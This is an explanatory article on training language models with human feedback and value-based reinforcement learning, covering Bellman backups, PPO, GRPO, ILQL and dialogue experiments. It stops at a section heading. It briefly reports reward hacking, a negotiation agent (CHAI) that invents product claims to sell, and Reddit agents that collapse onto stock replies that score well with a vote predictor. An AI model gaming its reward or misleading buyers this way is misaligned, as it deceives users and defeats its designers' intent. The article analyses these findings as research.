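# Combining human feedback with value-based reinforcement learning to train language models for sequential decisions

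## Sequential decisions, value functions and human preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. In a board game the reward is easy to define, such as one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody can write such a rule for a good conversation, so developers of language models use human judgments instead. Raters compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and that network's score serves as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

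A language model that holds a conversation or operates software tools makes a series of choices, and a choice that looks good at first can lead to a worse outcome. Value-based reinforcement learning addresses this problem by estimating how much reward will follow each possible choice over the rest of the interaction, so a step with no immediate benefit can get credit for what it makes possible. Combining this method with human feedback is difficult because people judge what they can see, and the method has to estimate the value of events that have not happened yet.

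Attempts to learn from human judgments are older than language models. In *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trace learning from numerical human rewards to the 2000s. Isbell and colleagues built a social-network agent that adjusted its behaviour to users' rewards, and Knox and Stone developed TAMER, a framework that models and predicts a person's rewards. Researchers then turned to comparisons, which are easier for people to give than numbers but harder for algorithms to use. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues emphasised a reward model that could generalise beyond the behaviour people had rated. Others applied the method to summarising text and later to general-purpose assistants.

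### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state s. The system takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′, which may depend partly on chance. A policy π gives a probability to each possible action in each state. Here the language model is the policy.

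Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the interaction:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, while at γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies its weight by 0.9.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the system follows the policy from there. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the Bellman equation that connects Q and V:

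Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ], where V(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

E denotes the average over any randomness in the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. The value of an action is therefore its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the optimal policy, the highest Q in the next state replaces the weighted sum.

The equation also gives a rule for learning values. An algorithm can wait until an interaction ends and average the returns it observes, or it can update earlier by setting the value of a step to the reward at that step plus its current estimate for the next one. This second update is a Bellman backup, and repeated backups pass information about the outcome back to the choices that led to it. Backups also work on a fixed set of recorded interactions. Learning only from such a set is called offline reinforcement learning, and it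 is appealing when each new interaction would take up a real user's time.

A conversation fits this frame at two scales. At the token level, an action is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as all the text so far and the next state as the same text with the new token at the end. This step is deterministic, so the expectation E drops out of the Bellman equation. At the turn level, an action is a whole message or tool call. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses turn-level actions. Its state is the dialogue so far, and the next state adds the model's message and the user's reply or a tool's result.

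If a model writes five messages of 200 tokens each in a conversation, it makes 1,000 decisions when each token counts as one, or five when each message does. The user's replies matter more than this choice of unit. Within a message, the model's choice of token fully determines the next state. After the last token, the user replies, and because that reply is uncertain, the Bellman equation must average over the possible replies. The simplified equation, which omits this average, therefore applies only within a single response.

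### An answer now or a question first

Suppose a user sends an ambiguous request. The chatbot can guess the meaning and answer at once, which leads to a final human rating of 0.5, or it can ask a clarifying question. If it asks, the user replies helpfully with probability 0.8 and the final rating is 0.9. Otherwise, the final rating is 0.3. The final rating is the only reward, and γ = 1.

Q(answer) = 0.5

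Q(ask) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Asking is better by 0.28. Its advantage depends on the current policy. If the chatbot now answers directly 70% of the time, V is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.584, so asking has an advantage of about +0.2 and answering has one of about −0.08. The reward for asking comes one turn later, so answering directly would be better if the discount factor γ were below roughly 0.64.

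A rater who sees only the first message has to choose between a complete answer and a question that has not yet given the user anything. The question's value of 0.78 depends on a reply the rater has not read, and the rater has to guess how patient the user is. A rater who puts the chance of a helpful reply at 0.3 would value the question at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48 and reasonably prefer the direct answer. A rater in a hurry may not look ahead at all and simply pick the message that looks finished. Lang and colleagues use the same case to argue against feedback on single turns, because a rater can hardly tell which message is better without seeing how the user reacts and how the chatbot then responds.

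Some evidence suggests that this affects real systems, though it is weaker than the arithmetic. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that language models guess at ambiguous requests because annotators rank only the next message and favour complete but presumptuous answers. They tested a remedy on ambiguous factual questions. For each question, they took the answers that different people had in mind and simulated one user per answer. Each simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. Direct answers were scored the same way and won all ties, to discourage needless questions.

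That score is an estimate of Q(ask) by sampling. Models trained on these labels scored 4–5% better on F1, which measures overlap between the given and expected answers, than models trained on labels of the first message alone. The gain held for three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The result is now two years old and comes from small models, simulated users and short factual answers.

Later models still showed this behaviour. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (December 2025) tested ten off-the-shelf language models in ambiguous conversations with simulated users of six temperaments. The models tended to answer too early, and they did worse as the dialogues grew longer. This kind of benchmark does not identify why models answer too early, so the link to how annotators label data is still a conjecture.

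### Training on pairwise comparisons

The standard method took shape around the release of ChatGPT. Lambert describes three stages, starting from a base model that has only learned to predict text. Developers first train the model on about 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. They then collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model, a network that predicts how people would score an output or an interaction. Finally, the model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last stage.

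A comparison produces a winner and no number. The Bradley–Terry model bridges the gap. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the probability of winning a comparison is the item's share of the two strengths together. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the probability of preferring A to B becomes the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores, as Lambert derives:

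P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training minimises the following loss over all pairs, where x is the prompt:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response one point higher, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and the scores have no natural zero.

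The last stage does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the response and π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Optimising hard enough against it can lead to reward hacking, behaviour that scores highly on the reward but is not what the designers wanted.

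For a single response, this problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose 60% of raters who see only the first message prefer the direct answer to the clarifying question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the direct answer then scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference policy gives the two openings equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained model answers directly about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred that. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this.

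In this recipe, the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action, is a single message. Lambert explains that the prompts come from a dataset and the model's response doesn't affect the next prompt, so each episode ends with the response. The score applies to the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to count early tokens less than late ones, and implementations set the discount factor γ to 1. Researchers call such a one-step problem a "bandit", after the slot machine. A longer horizon would also require user replies during training, from people or a simulator, which a dataset of prompts doesn't contain. Lambert adds that discounting may become relevant again for models that call tools, execute code and browse the web, where later steps are separate decisions with their own consequences.

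The one-step view is not applied consistently. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reward model treats a response as a single action, while the most common algorithm of the time estimated a value at every token. In practice, the preference reward is given at the last token and each earlier token receives only its share of the penalty, so the value function has to predict the score of the whole response from an unfinished one.

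### Where the policy comes from

Algorithms differ in what they do with a value estimate. In strictly value-based methods the policy has no separate existence, because it follows from Q. The simplest rule is to take the action with the highest Q. Rafailov and colleagues write down a softer one:

π(a | s) = e^( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Here V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, set so that the probabilities add up to one. With the correct Q-values of 0.78 and 0.5, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the chatbot from the example would ask its question 94% of the time. The policy needs no further training once Q is correct, but errors in Q cause errors in the policy in the same states.

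Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V or Q and is used only during training, to evaluate the actor's choices. The best-known example is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The model writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them. At each token, the critic predicts the return still to come. In the simplest version, the advantage is the return that followed minus this prediction. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens with a negative one become less so. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set ratio, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. The critic learns by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

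All this requires memory for four networks: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference policy. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), the critic is usually about as large as the policy.

Policy-gradient methods without a critic get their standard of comparison from sampling. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, generates a group of responses to the same prompt and computes for each

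A = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response then receives the same advantage. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a similar method, compares each response with the average of the others and omits the division.

In the clarifying-question example, suppose a group contains four whole conversations. Two open with a direct answer and score 0.5. The other two open with the question, and one scores 0.9 because the user replies helpfully, while the other scores 0.3 because the user does not. The mean is 0.55, so before the division the advantages are −0.05 for each direct answer and +0.35 and −0.25 for the two questions. The same question gets a positive advantage in one conversation and a negative one in the other only because the users replied differently. Over many groups these differences average out, and asking scores higher than answering directly. An accurate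 Q-function would assign the question a value of 0.78 in both conversations.

As of 2026, researchers mostly train language models without a critic. *EVPO* (April 2026) describes a move from PPO to critic-free methods and calls GRPO the "dominant paradigm". *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) says more cautiously that PPO had been the dominant approach and that recent work favours methods such as GRPO. The shift is less uniform where the reward comes from people, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (July 2026), a review, still names PPO as the principal algorithm for human feedback. This is compatible with the other accounts because GRPO owes much of its popularity to reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer.

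Strictly value-based training is uncommon by any of these accounts. The developers of the most capable models do not publish their full methods, so "mostly" refers to open models and published research. On sequential decisions, *EVPO* reports that giving every token in a long interaction the same credit works badly, and that some frameworks for multi-turn training, including RAGEN, have brought back the critic to keep training stable.

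### Four ways to bring the two together

The most direct proposal is to fit a reward model to human judgments and then learn a Q-function from its scores. Human judgments then define what counts as a good outcome, and Bellman backups pass its value back to the early steps that lead to it. A competing interpretation is that people who prefer one course of action are already judging how good its choices were given what they lead to. Preferences would then be evidence about advantages, which would also help explain direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Lang and colleagues instead have raters compare two finished conversations, and the algorithm estimates what each message contributed. The most cautious approach keeps the optimisation horizon at one step and asks people to approve or reject each action according to where they expect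 it to lead. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own.

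## Learning a reward from people and then a Q-function from the reward

The two-stage approach rests on a division of labour. People can usually tell whether a finished conversation went well, but they struggle to say which of a dozen messages made the difference. Bellman backups can work that out, but only once somebody has defined a good outcome. Given a reward r̂ fitted to human judgments, the algorithm repeats the update

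Q(s, a) ← r̂(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

In the clarifying-question example, a rater would only have to score the final answer at 0.9 or 0.3. Nobody would have to guess how patient the user is, because the recordings include users' replies.

The recordings don't have to show good behaviour either. Suppose one chatbot asks the right question but makes poor use of the reply, while another guesses wrongly, gets corrected and then gives an excellent answer. Neither conversation is worth imitating as a whole, but a Q-function can in principle combine the good first half of one with the good second half of the other, which researchers call stitching. Imitation cannot do this, even if only the best conversations are kept. In language, the state is all the text so far, so two conversations almost never reach the same state, and stitching works only as far as the network generalizes across similar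 histories.

Learning from recordings also spares people the early trial and error, when a chatbot would mostly produce nonsense. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, gives this as the reason offline methods suit dialogue, and its earliest example is a flight-booking system from 2008.

### Laughter and sentiment in live chats

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to open-ended chat in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put more than 40 chatbots online, let people talk to them, and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and chatbot reply. They computed the reward from the users' reactions, without asking for ratings. They measured laughter by counting "ha" in the user's next message, and sentiment with a network that predicts emojis, each of which had a weight set by hand. Other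 terms rewarded a shift from negative to positive sentiment, the number of words the user typed, the length of the conversation, and similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply. The chatbot also earned half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark. These seven terms had nearly equal weight in the total reward.

The Q-function estimated values for individual tokens from a vocabulary of 20,000. Within a message, each backup used the value of the chatbot's next token. At the end of a message, the algorithm appended the user's reply to the text and used the value of the first token of the chatbot's next message. This backup therefore included the uncertain human reply, which the simplified Bellman equation for a single response leaves out.

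Plain Q-learning failed on these data. Recordings cover a tiny share of possible sentences, and the maximum in the update picks out strings whose values are too high because nobody has tried them. The resulting chatbot asked a question in every message, always used the full 30 tokens, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Jaques and colleagues therefore replaced the reward at each token with

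r / c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

Here p is the reference policy, and c sets the balance between earning reward and staying close to p. The two logarithms, summed over a conversation, amount to the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF. They also ran the network that supplies future values five times, with different units switched off at random, and kept the lowest estimate. Paid raters then chatted with the resulting chatbots and scored them on five 7-point scales. The best penalised chatbot scored 14.67 out of 35, compared with 11.91 for plain Q-learning.

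The follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, contains a more demanding comparison. They trained on 45,179 pairs, recruited 80 new raters, and included the supervised model from which all the training had started. Users reacted more positively to the two chatbots with the penalty (0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations above the overall average) than to the supervised model (0.04 below it). But people rated the two chatbots worse, at 12.18 and 11.30 points against 16.03, with the widest gap in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had scored well and repeated themselves.

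In this experiment, the second stage worked, since Q-learning raised laughter and sentiment, but the first stage failed because these were poor substitutes for what people want from a conversation. When Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on one reward at a time, the one whose reward penalised repetition got the highest total rating, 15.48, which did not exceed the supervised model's score. Users seldom pressed the buttons for liking or disliking a message, and the chatbot trained on these votes did not win more of them. A reward model in the usual sense is useful when votes are sparse, because it can predict votes for messages on which nobody voted.

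These experiments show little about planning over several turns. The appendix to the 2019 paper gives a discount factor of 0.5, and each action is one token. If the discount applies at every token, as the paper's equations imply, a reward that arrives ten tokens later keeps about a thousandth of its weight. The user's reply to the next message would then barely affect the Q-values, and the end of the conversation would affect them even less. For the conversation-length reward, Jaques and colleagues avoided this problem by using a formula, rather than the Q-function, to spread the reward over the earlier messages.

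### Choosing among whole messages

Planning further ahead is easier when each decision covers a whole turn, since a negotiation then takes perhaps ten decisions. In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) used conversations between paid participants to train a seller that haggles over goods from 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. Earlier dialogue systems of this kind mostly chose among abstract moves, such as a greeting or a counter-offer, and filled in templates. CHAI instead generates the wording with GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. After training on the recorded negotiations, GPT-2 generates five candidate messages, and a simple rule sets five candidate prices. A small Q-network scores all 25 combinations, and the seller samples one with probability proportional to e^Q, because always taking the highest Q made it monotonous.

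Training also relies on GPT-2's proposals. The backup takes the highest Q-value among a handful of them for the next state, so the Q-network doesn't have to evaluate arbitrary strings. The reward is ten times the ratio of sale price to list price, with a penalty of 20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection. This reward uses no human judgment, so CHAI tests only the second stage. It isolates that stage well because one baseline is the same GPT-2 without a Q-function.

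Against five simulated buyers, GPT-2 alone closed 33% of its deals and earned 21% of the list price on average, counting failed deals as zero. The best version of CHAI closed 89% and earned 67%. An older system with hand-designed negotiation moves earned about the same revenue, 66%, but closed fewer deals. Sixteen people then negotiated twice with each of three agents and rated the conversations. CHAI scored 15.84 out of 20 and GPT-2 alone scored 12.84. Fluency hardly differed, as expected, because both use the same language model, but CHAI scored 3.91 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.66 for GPT-2 alone. In one published conversation, a buyer asks whether the rent could come down to $3,000, and GPT-2 alone offers $2,200, which is less than the buyer proposed.

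A price is also an incomplete reward. In another conversation, CHAI tells a buyer that a phone comes with a charger and has been used for only a month, but the advertisement mentions neither. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not favour the truth. A human rater who could see the advertisement could give the seller a lower rating for such claims, so learning a reward from people matters even in a task with an obvious measure of success.

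### Implicit Language Q-Learning, step by step

CHAI has to generate candidate messages before training and again at every turn. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) removed this step by working on tokens and changing the loss function to replace the search for the best next action. Its algorithm, ILQL, is the most developed version of the second stage from this period.

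Training starts from copies of GPT-2 small. One copy learns to imitate the recorded text and becomes a supervised policy, π_data. Another copy gets extra output layers, called heads. A Q head outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a V head outputs a single number for the text so far. ILQL trains two Q heads and uses the lower estimate. A third network, whose weights slowly follow those of the second, supplies these Q estimates when the V head is trained, so that the training targets change gradually.

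The Q head learns by reducing the squared error

( r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

with γ = 0.99. This update contains no maximum. The maximum comes in through the V head, which minimises

weight × ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )²

where a is the recorded token. The weight is τ if Q lies above V, and 1 − τ if Q lies below it. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V settles at the average. As τ rises towards 1, placing V too low costs more than placing it too high, so V moves towards the best of the recorded actions. Statisticians call the result an expectile.

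The clarifying-question example shows this effect in numbers if each message counts as one action. Suppose that 70% of the recorded chatbots answered at once, with a Q of 0.5, and 30% asked first, with a Q of 0.78. At τ = 0.5, V is 0.584, the ordinary average. V rises to 0.64 at τ = 0.7, 0.72 at τ = 0.9, and 0.77 at τ = 0.99. The loss uses only actions that occur in the data, so as τ approaches 1, V approaches the Q of the best recorded action without requiring the value of an unrecorded one.

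Using separate Q and V heads also keeps lucky conversations from inflating the value estimates. The Q head averages over the users' replies, so it values asking at 0.78 even though some conversations that opened with the question ended at 0.9. The V head then gives more weight to the better action. An expectile taken directly over the final ratings would instead give more weight to the conversations with the most helpful users.

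One gap remains, because the Q head also outputs numbers for tokens that nobody wrote at that point, and neither loss controls them. ILQL adds a third term,

−α log( e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′) )

which raises the recorded token's value relative to all the others. It has the same form as the loss for predicting the next token, so it adds almost no computation.

To generate text, ILQL doesn't train a new policy. It takes the supervised model and shifts its log-probabilities:

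log π(a | s) = log π_data(a | s) + w · ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. V is the same for every token, so it cancels out in this step and matters only in training. Snell and colleagues call the multiplier β, but a larger w means less imitation, the opposite of the penalty weight β in RLHF. In the example, w = 4 raises the probability of asking first from 30% to 57%, and w = 16 raises it to 97%. Developers can trade reward against variety by changing w, without retraining.

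### An opening that usually goes wrong

Snell and colleagues explain the benefit of repeated backups with imaginary film reviews. The reward is a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive a review is. Ten percent of the reviews open with "The movie wasn't good", then become very positive and score +1.0. Another 45% open the same way but stay negative and score −1.0. The remaining 45% open with "The movie was", offer mild praise and score +0.5.

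Averaging what followed each opening gives "wasn't" a value of

( 0.10 × 1.0 + 0.45 × (−1.0) ) / 0.55 = −0.64

and "was" a value of +0.5. The paper's figure prints −6.4 for the first value, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, since no review scores below −1. A method that stops at these averages chooses "was" and never writes a rave. Snell and colleagues call this single-step learning: it estimates how well the recorded writers did and improves on them once. With repeated backups, the state after "wasn't good" takes the value of its best continuation, +1.0, and the opening inherits it.

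The value of +1.0 assumes an exact maximum, but the expectile only approximates one. Two elevenths of the reviews that open with "wasn't" end at +1.0 and nine elevenths at −1.0. If these reviews diverge at a single token, τ = 0.9 gives that point a value of only +0.33, which is still lower than the value of "was". "Wasn't" gets the higher value only when τ exceeds about 0.93. Snell and colleagues used values of τ between 0.6 and 0.9. The value of "wasn't" could rise further if the reviews branch at several tokens, because the expectile is then applied several times.

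Snell and colleagues tested the idea on Wordle, a game in which players have six attempts to guess a five-letter word, with a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. One artificial dataset copied the structure of the film reviews. A strong player supplied 9% of the games. A saboteur, who copied the strong player's first two guesses and then repeated them, supplied 45.5%, and a mediocre player supplied the rest. ILQL gave the strong opening the higher value more often than single-step learning did. They then used 214,930 human games posted on Twitter, filling in plausible words because the posts showed only the coloured squares. The gap was smaller on these games, with ILQL scoring −2.13, single-step learning −2.23 and plain imitation −2.61. Repeated backups therefore helped on human data too, but the situation in which they are essential seems to be much rarer there than in the artificial set.

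### Questions about a hidden picture

The main test of dialogue used Visual Dialogue, a game in which an agent asks questions about a picture it cannot see and another model answers. The agent loses one point per turn until the conversation identifies the picture well enough. Snell and colleagues added a second reward that subtracts two more points whenever the answer is exactly "yes" or "no", and a third, stricter one that also penalizes vague replies such as "I can't tell". The recorded questioners had often asked yes/no questions, so their behaviour was nearly optimal for the standard reward but poor for the other two.

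| Training method | Standard | Yes/no penalty | Strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues (filtered fine-tuning) | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitation of all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL gained nothing on the standard reward. With the penalties, both value-based methods did far better than imitation, including imitation of the best dialogues. This supports the claim that value learning can learn good behaviour from mediocre recordings. However, most of the improvement did not need repeated backups. On the yes/no task, single-step learning achieved about 94% of ILQL's improvement over imitating everything.

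The remaining gap of 0.34 points is also uncertain. If the margins of 0.13 and 0.14 that Snell and colleagues report are standard errors, the gap is less than twice its standard error. They also reported only the best setting for each method, after trying twelve for ILQL and four for single-step learning. The gap of 1.06 under the strict penalty is harder to attribute to chance. One result doesn't fit the film-review story. With text chosen by Q alone, the yes/no score was best at τ = 0.7 and fell to −5.89, almost the single-step result, at τ = 0.9, even though the higher τ approximates the maximum more closely.

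Repeated backups mattered more when an action was a whole message. Turn-level ILQL scored −5.89, while turn-level single-step learning scored −7.35. CHAI, adapted to the same task, scored −5.57, matching token-level ILQL, but it depended more on its settings and took 12 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 for ILQL. The method that Jaques and colleagues had used scored only −10.05 and was unstable in training, though Snell and colleagues note that more careful tuning might have helped it.

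The way the Q-function is used to generate text also affects the score. The yes/no score of −5.57 came from choosing tokens by Q alone, without the supervised model. On the human Wordle data, the same method lost every game and scored −6.00. The third loss term may explain the difference, because its weight α was 1.0 in Visual Dialogue and 0.0001 in Wordle. At that lower weight, it could have done little to keep the Q-values of unseen tokens low. When Snell and colleagues instead trained a separate policy from the Q-values, one setting scored −5.96 and two others scored about −12.

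The higher scores came with little change in the language. On the yes/no task, overlap with the questions that people had asked fell from 27 points for plain imitation to 25 for ILQL. The questions could still be dull. In one printed dialogue under the strict penalty, the agent asks about the colour of people's shirts and trousers, gets the answer "black" each time, and asks about both again. Rules supplied the rewards and a model supplied the answers, so these scores don't measure whether a person would enjoy the conversation. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards, and researchers have since developed Q-learning methods for larger language models.

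### Upvotes and toxicity on Reddit

The ILQL experiments take human judgment from Reddit votes, but each interaction in that task is a single comment. Snell and colleagues trained agents to reply to posts, using 4 million recorded comments. One reward used an automatic toxicity filter and gave 0 for harmless text, −5 for moderately toxic text and −10 for highly toxic text. The other gave +10 if a comment had a positive number of upvotes and 0 otherwise. A second network, trained on separate comments to predict votes, scored the agents' new comments. In one variant, the agent also trained on that network's predictions, making this variant the closest of all these experiments to the full two-stage recipe.

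ILQL avoided toxic comments better than imitation did. Its best score was 0.0, at w = 32, compared with −0.74 for imitating only harmless comments and −3.51 for imitating all comments. Its comments had little variety left at w = 32, but at w = 8 it still scored −0.12, with about as much variety as the agent that imitated only harmless comments. In a small user study, 41 people judged none of 164 ILQL comments toxic at w = 32 and 4 of 164 at w = 4, compared with 12 of 158 from the agent that imitated harmless comments and 43 of 159 from the one that imitated everything.

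Snell and colleagues attribute the advantage to disagreement in the labels. Filtered imitation copies any comment that happened to receive a good label. A Q-function estimates the average label for similar text, so using it steers the model away from comments that people would judge differently. To check this, they relabelled the moderately toxic comments at random as either harmless or highly toxic. ILQL stayed at 0.0, while the filtered imitator fell from −0.74 to −1.61. Single-step learning also stayed at 0.0, so estimating average rewards was enough without repeated backups. Random noise is easier to handle than an error that most raters share, which averaging does not remove.

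The upvote results look even stronger at first, with scores of 9.83 for ILQL, 7.06 for imitation of upvoted comments and 6.23 for single-step learning, but the entropy figures in the appendix make them less convincing. Entropy measures how varied a policy's output is, and the appendix reports it for each policy in units called nats.

| Training method | Predicted upvote score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
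| ILQL, w = 1 | 6.29 | 39.1 |
| ILQL, w = 4 | 7.47 | 7.9 |
| ILQL, w = 32 | 9.83 | 0.2 |
| Single-step learning, w = 1 | 6.23 | 33.8 |
| Single-step learning, w = 32 | 0.09 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of upvoted comments | 7.06 | 100.8 |
| Imitation of all comments | 4.87 | 127.7 |

An entropy of 0.2 nats corresponds to about 1.2 equally likely replies, so at its best score the agent wrote practically the same reply every time it saw a given post. At w = 1, when its comments were still varied, it scored below the filtered imitator, whose comments were even more varied. Single-step learning also collapsed at high w, but onto replies that the vote predictor rated poorly. Much of the difference between 9.83 and 6.23 therefore reflects which stock replies each method could settle on without losing points. Overlap with human-written comments fell from 7 points for plain imitation to 0.15 for ILQL at w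 = 32.

People did not confirm the scores either. In early trials, Snell and colleagues found that raters could not reliably judge whether a comment would win upvotes, because they did not have the thread or know the community, and many comments were short phrases such as "Thank you". The evaluation therefore rests entirely on the vote predictor. A policy that finds a few phrases the predictor scores highly can get close to the maximum score whether or not Reddit users would like them.

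The same collapse makes it hard to tell whether training for upvotes makes a model rude. When Snell and colleagues ran the upvote agents' comments through the toxicity filter, the average was −5.00, the level for moderately toxic text. The reported margin is ±0.00, which suggests that practically every comment fell into the middle category, as would happen if an agent had only a handful of stock replies. Those replies may have been rude, or the filter may have misjudged a harmless phrase. Plain imitation of Reddit had already scored −3.51, so part of the toxicity was in the data before anyone rewarded votes. The user study doesn't resolve the question, because its toxicity questions covered only the agents trained to avoid toxic text. A fair test would compare upvote agents at a low w, where they still write varied comments, but Snell and colleagues report these agents' toxicity only at their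 highest-scoring settings.

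## Reading human preferences as advantages instead of rewards

The two-stage approach treats a human judgment as a reward for what has just happened and uses the Q-function to estimate future rewards. That works if people rate only finished conversations. In ordinary RLHF, however, they compare single messages, and a thoughtful rater who prefers a clarifying question to a hasty answer has already considered how the question will affect the rest of the conversation. Such a judgment is closer to a Q-value or an advantage than to a reward, so an algorithm that adds a learned value to it counts future rewards twice.

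In the clarifying-question example, a far-sighted rater would score the question at 0.78 and the direct answer at 0.5. The direct answer ends the conversation, so its Q-value stays at 0.5. After the question, the user replies and the chatbot gives a final answer, which earns 0.78 on average. A Bellman backup that treats the rater's first score as a reward computes

Q(ask) = 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.56

Asking the question still has the higher value, but by 1.06 instead of 0.28. The error changes behaviour when asking is slightly worse than answering. If the request is clear, for example, a direct answer might score 0.9, while a needless question leads to a score of 0.8 because it wastes the user's time. The backup gives the question a value of 1.6, so the chatbot learns to ask it. Each extra turn adds another score, so the method favours long conversations.

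The double count disappears if the score measures only how far a choice falls short of the best one. This score is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where the star means that the system acts optimally from then on. The best action has an A* of 0, and every worse action has an A* below 0. For the ambiguous request, asking scores 0 and answering directly scores −0.28. The best choice at the next step also scores 0, so a backup adds nothing and the totals stay correct.

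### Summed reward and regret

The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, is that people add up rewards. A rater sees two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour, and the Bradley–Terry model compares their totals:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ( sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2 )

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead. If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

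regret = V*(start) − ( sum of rewards + V*(end) )

A segment's regret is the return it lost compared with the best possible play. The probability of preferring segment 1 is then σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1).

In a game that deducts one point per move until the player reaches a goal, a player who starts five moves away has V*(start) = −5. If the player's first two moves both lead towards the goal, three moves remain and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If both lead away from it, seven remain and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Each segment earned −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will be indifferent. The regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the player who approached the goal. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher reward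 so far, because only the second has been penalized for damage.

When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck by defining the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the negative of the optimal advantage. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad choice even if the ticket wins, whereas the summed-reward model ranks buying a winning ticket above keeping the money. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that instructions or the rating interface influence which they choose. The regret model also requires raters to recognise good decisions, which is harder in unfamiliar fields.

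The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, involve no chance and run to the end of the episode. Two responses to the same prompt meet these conditions if the exchange ends with the response, so comparing them cannot show which model describes the raters.

### Human judgments in a delivery game

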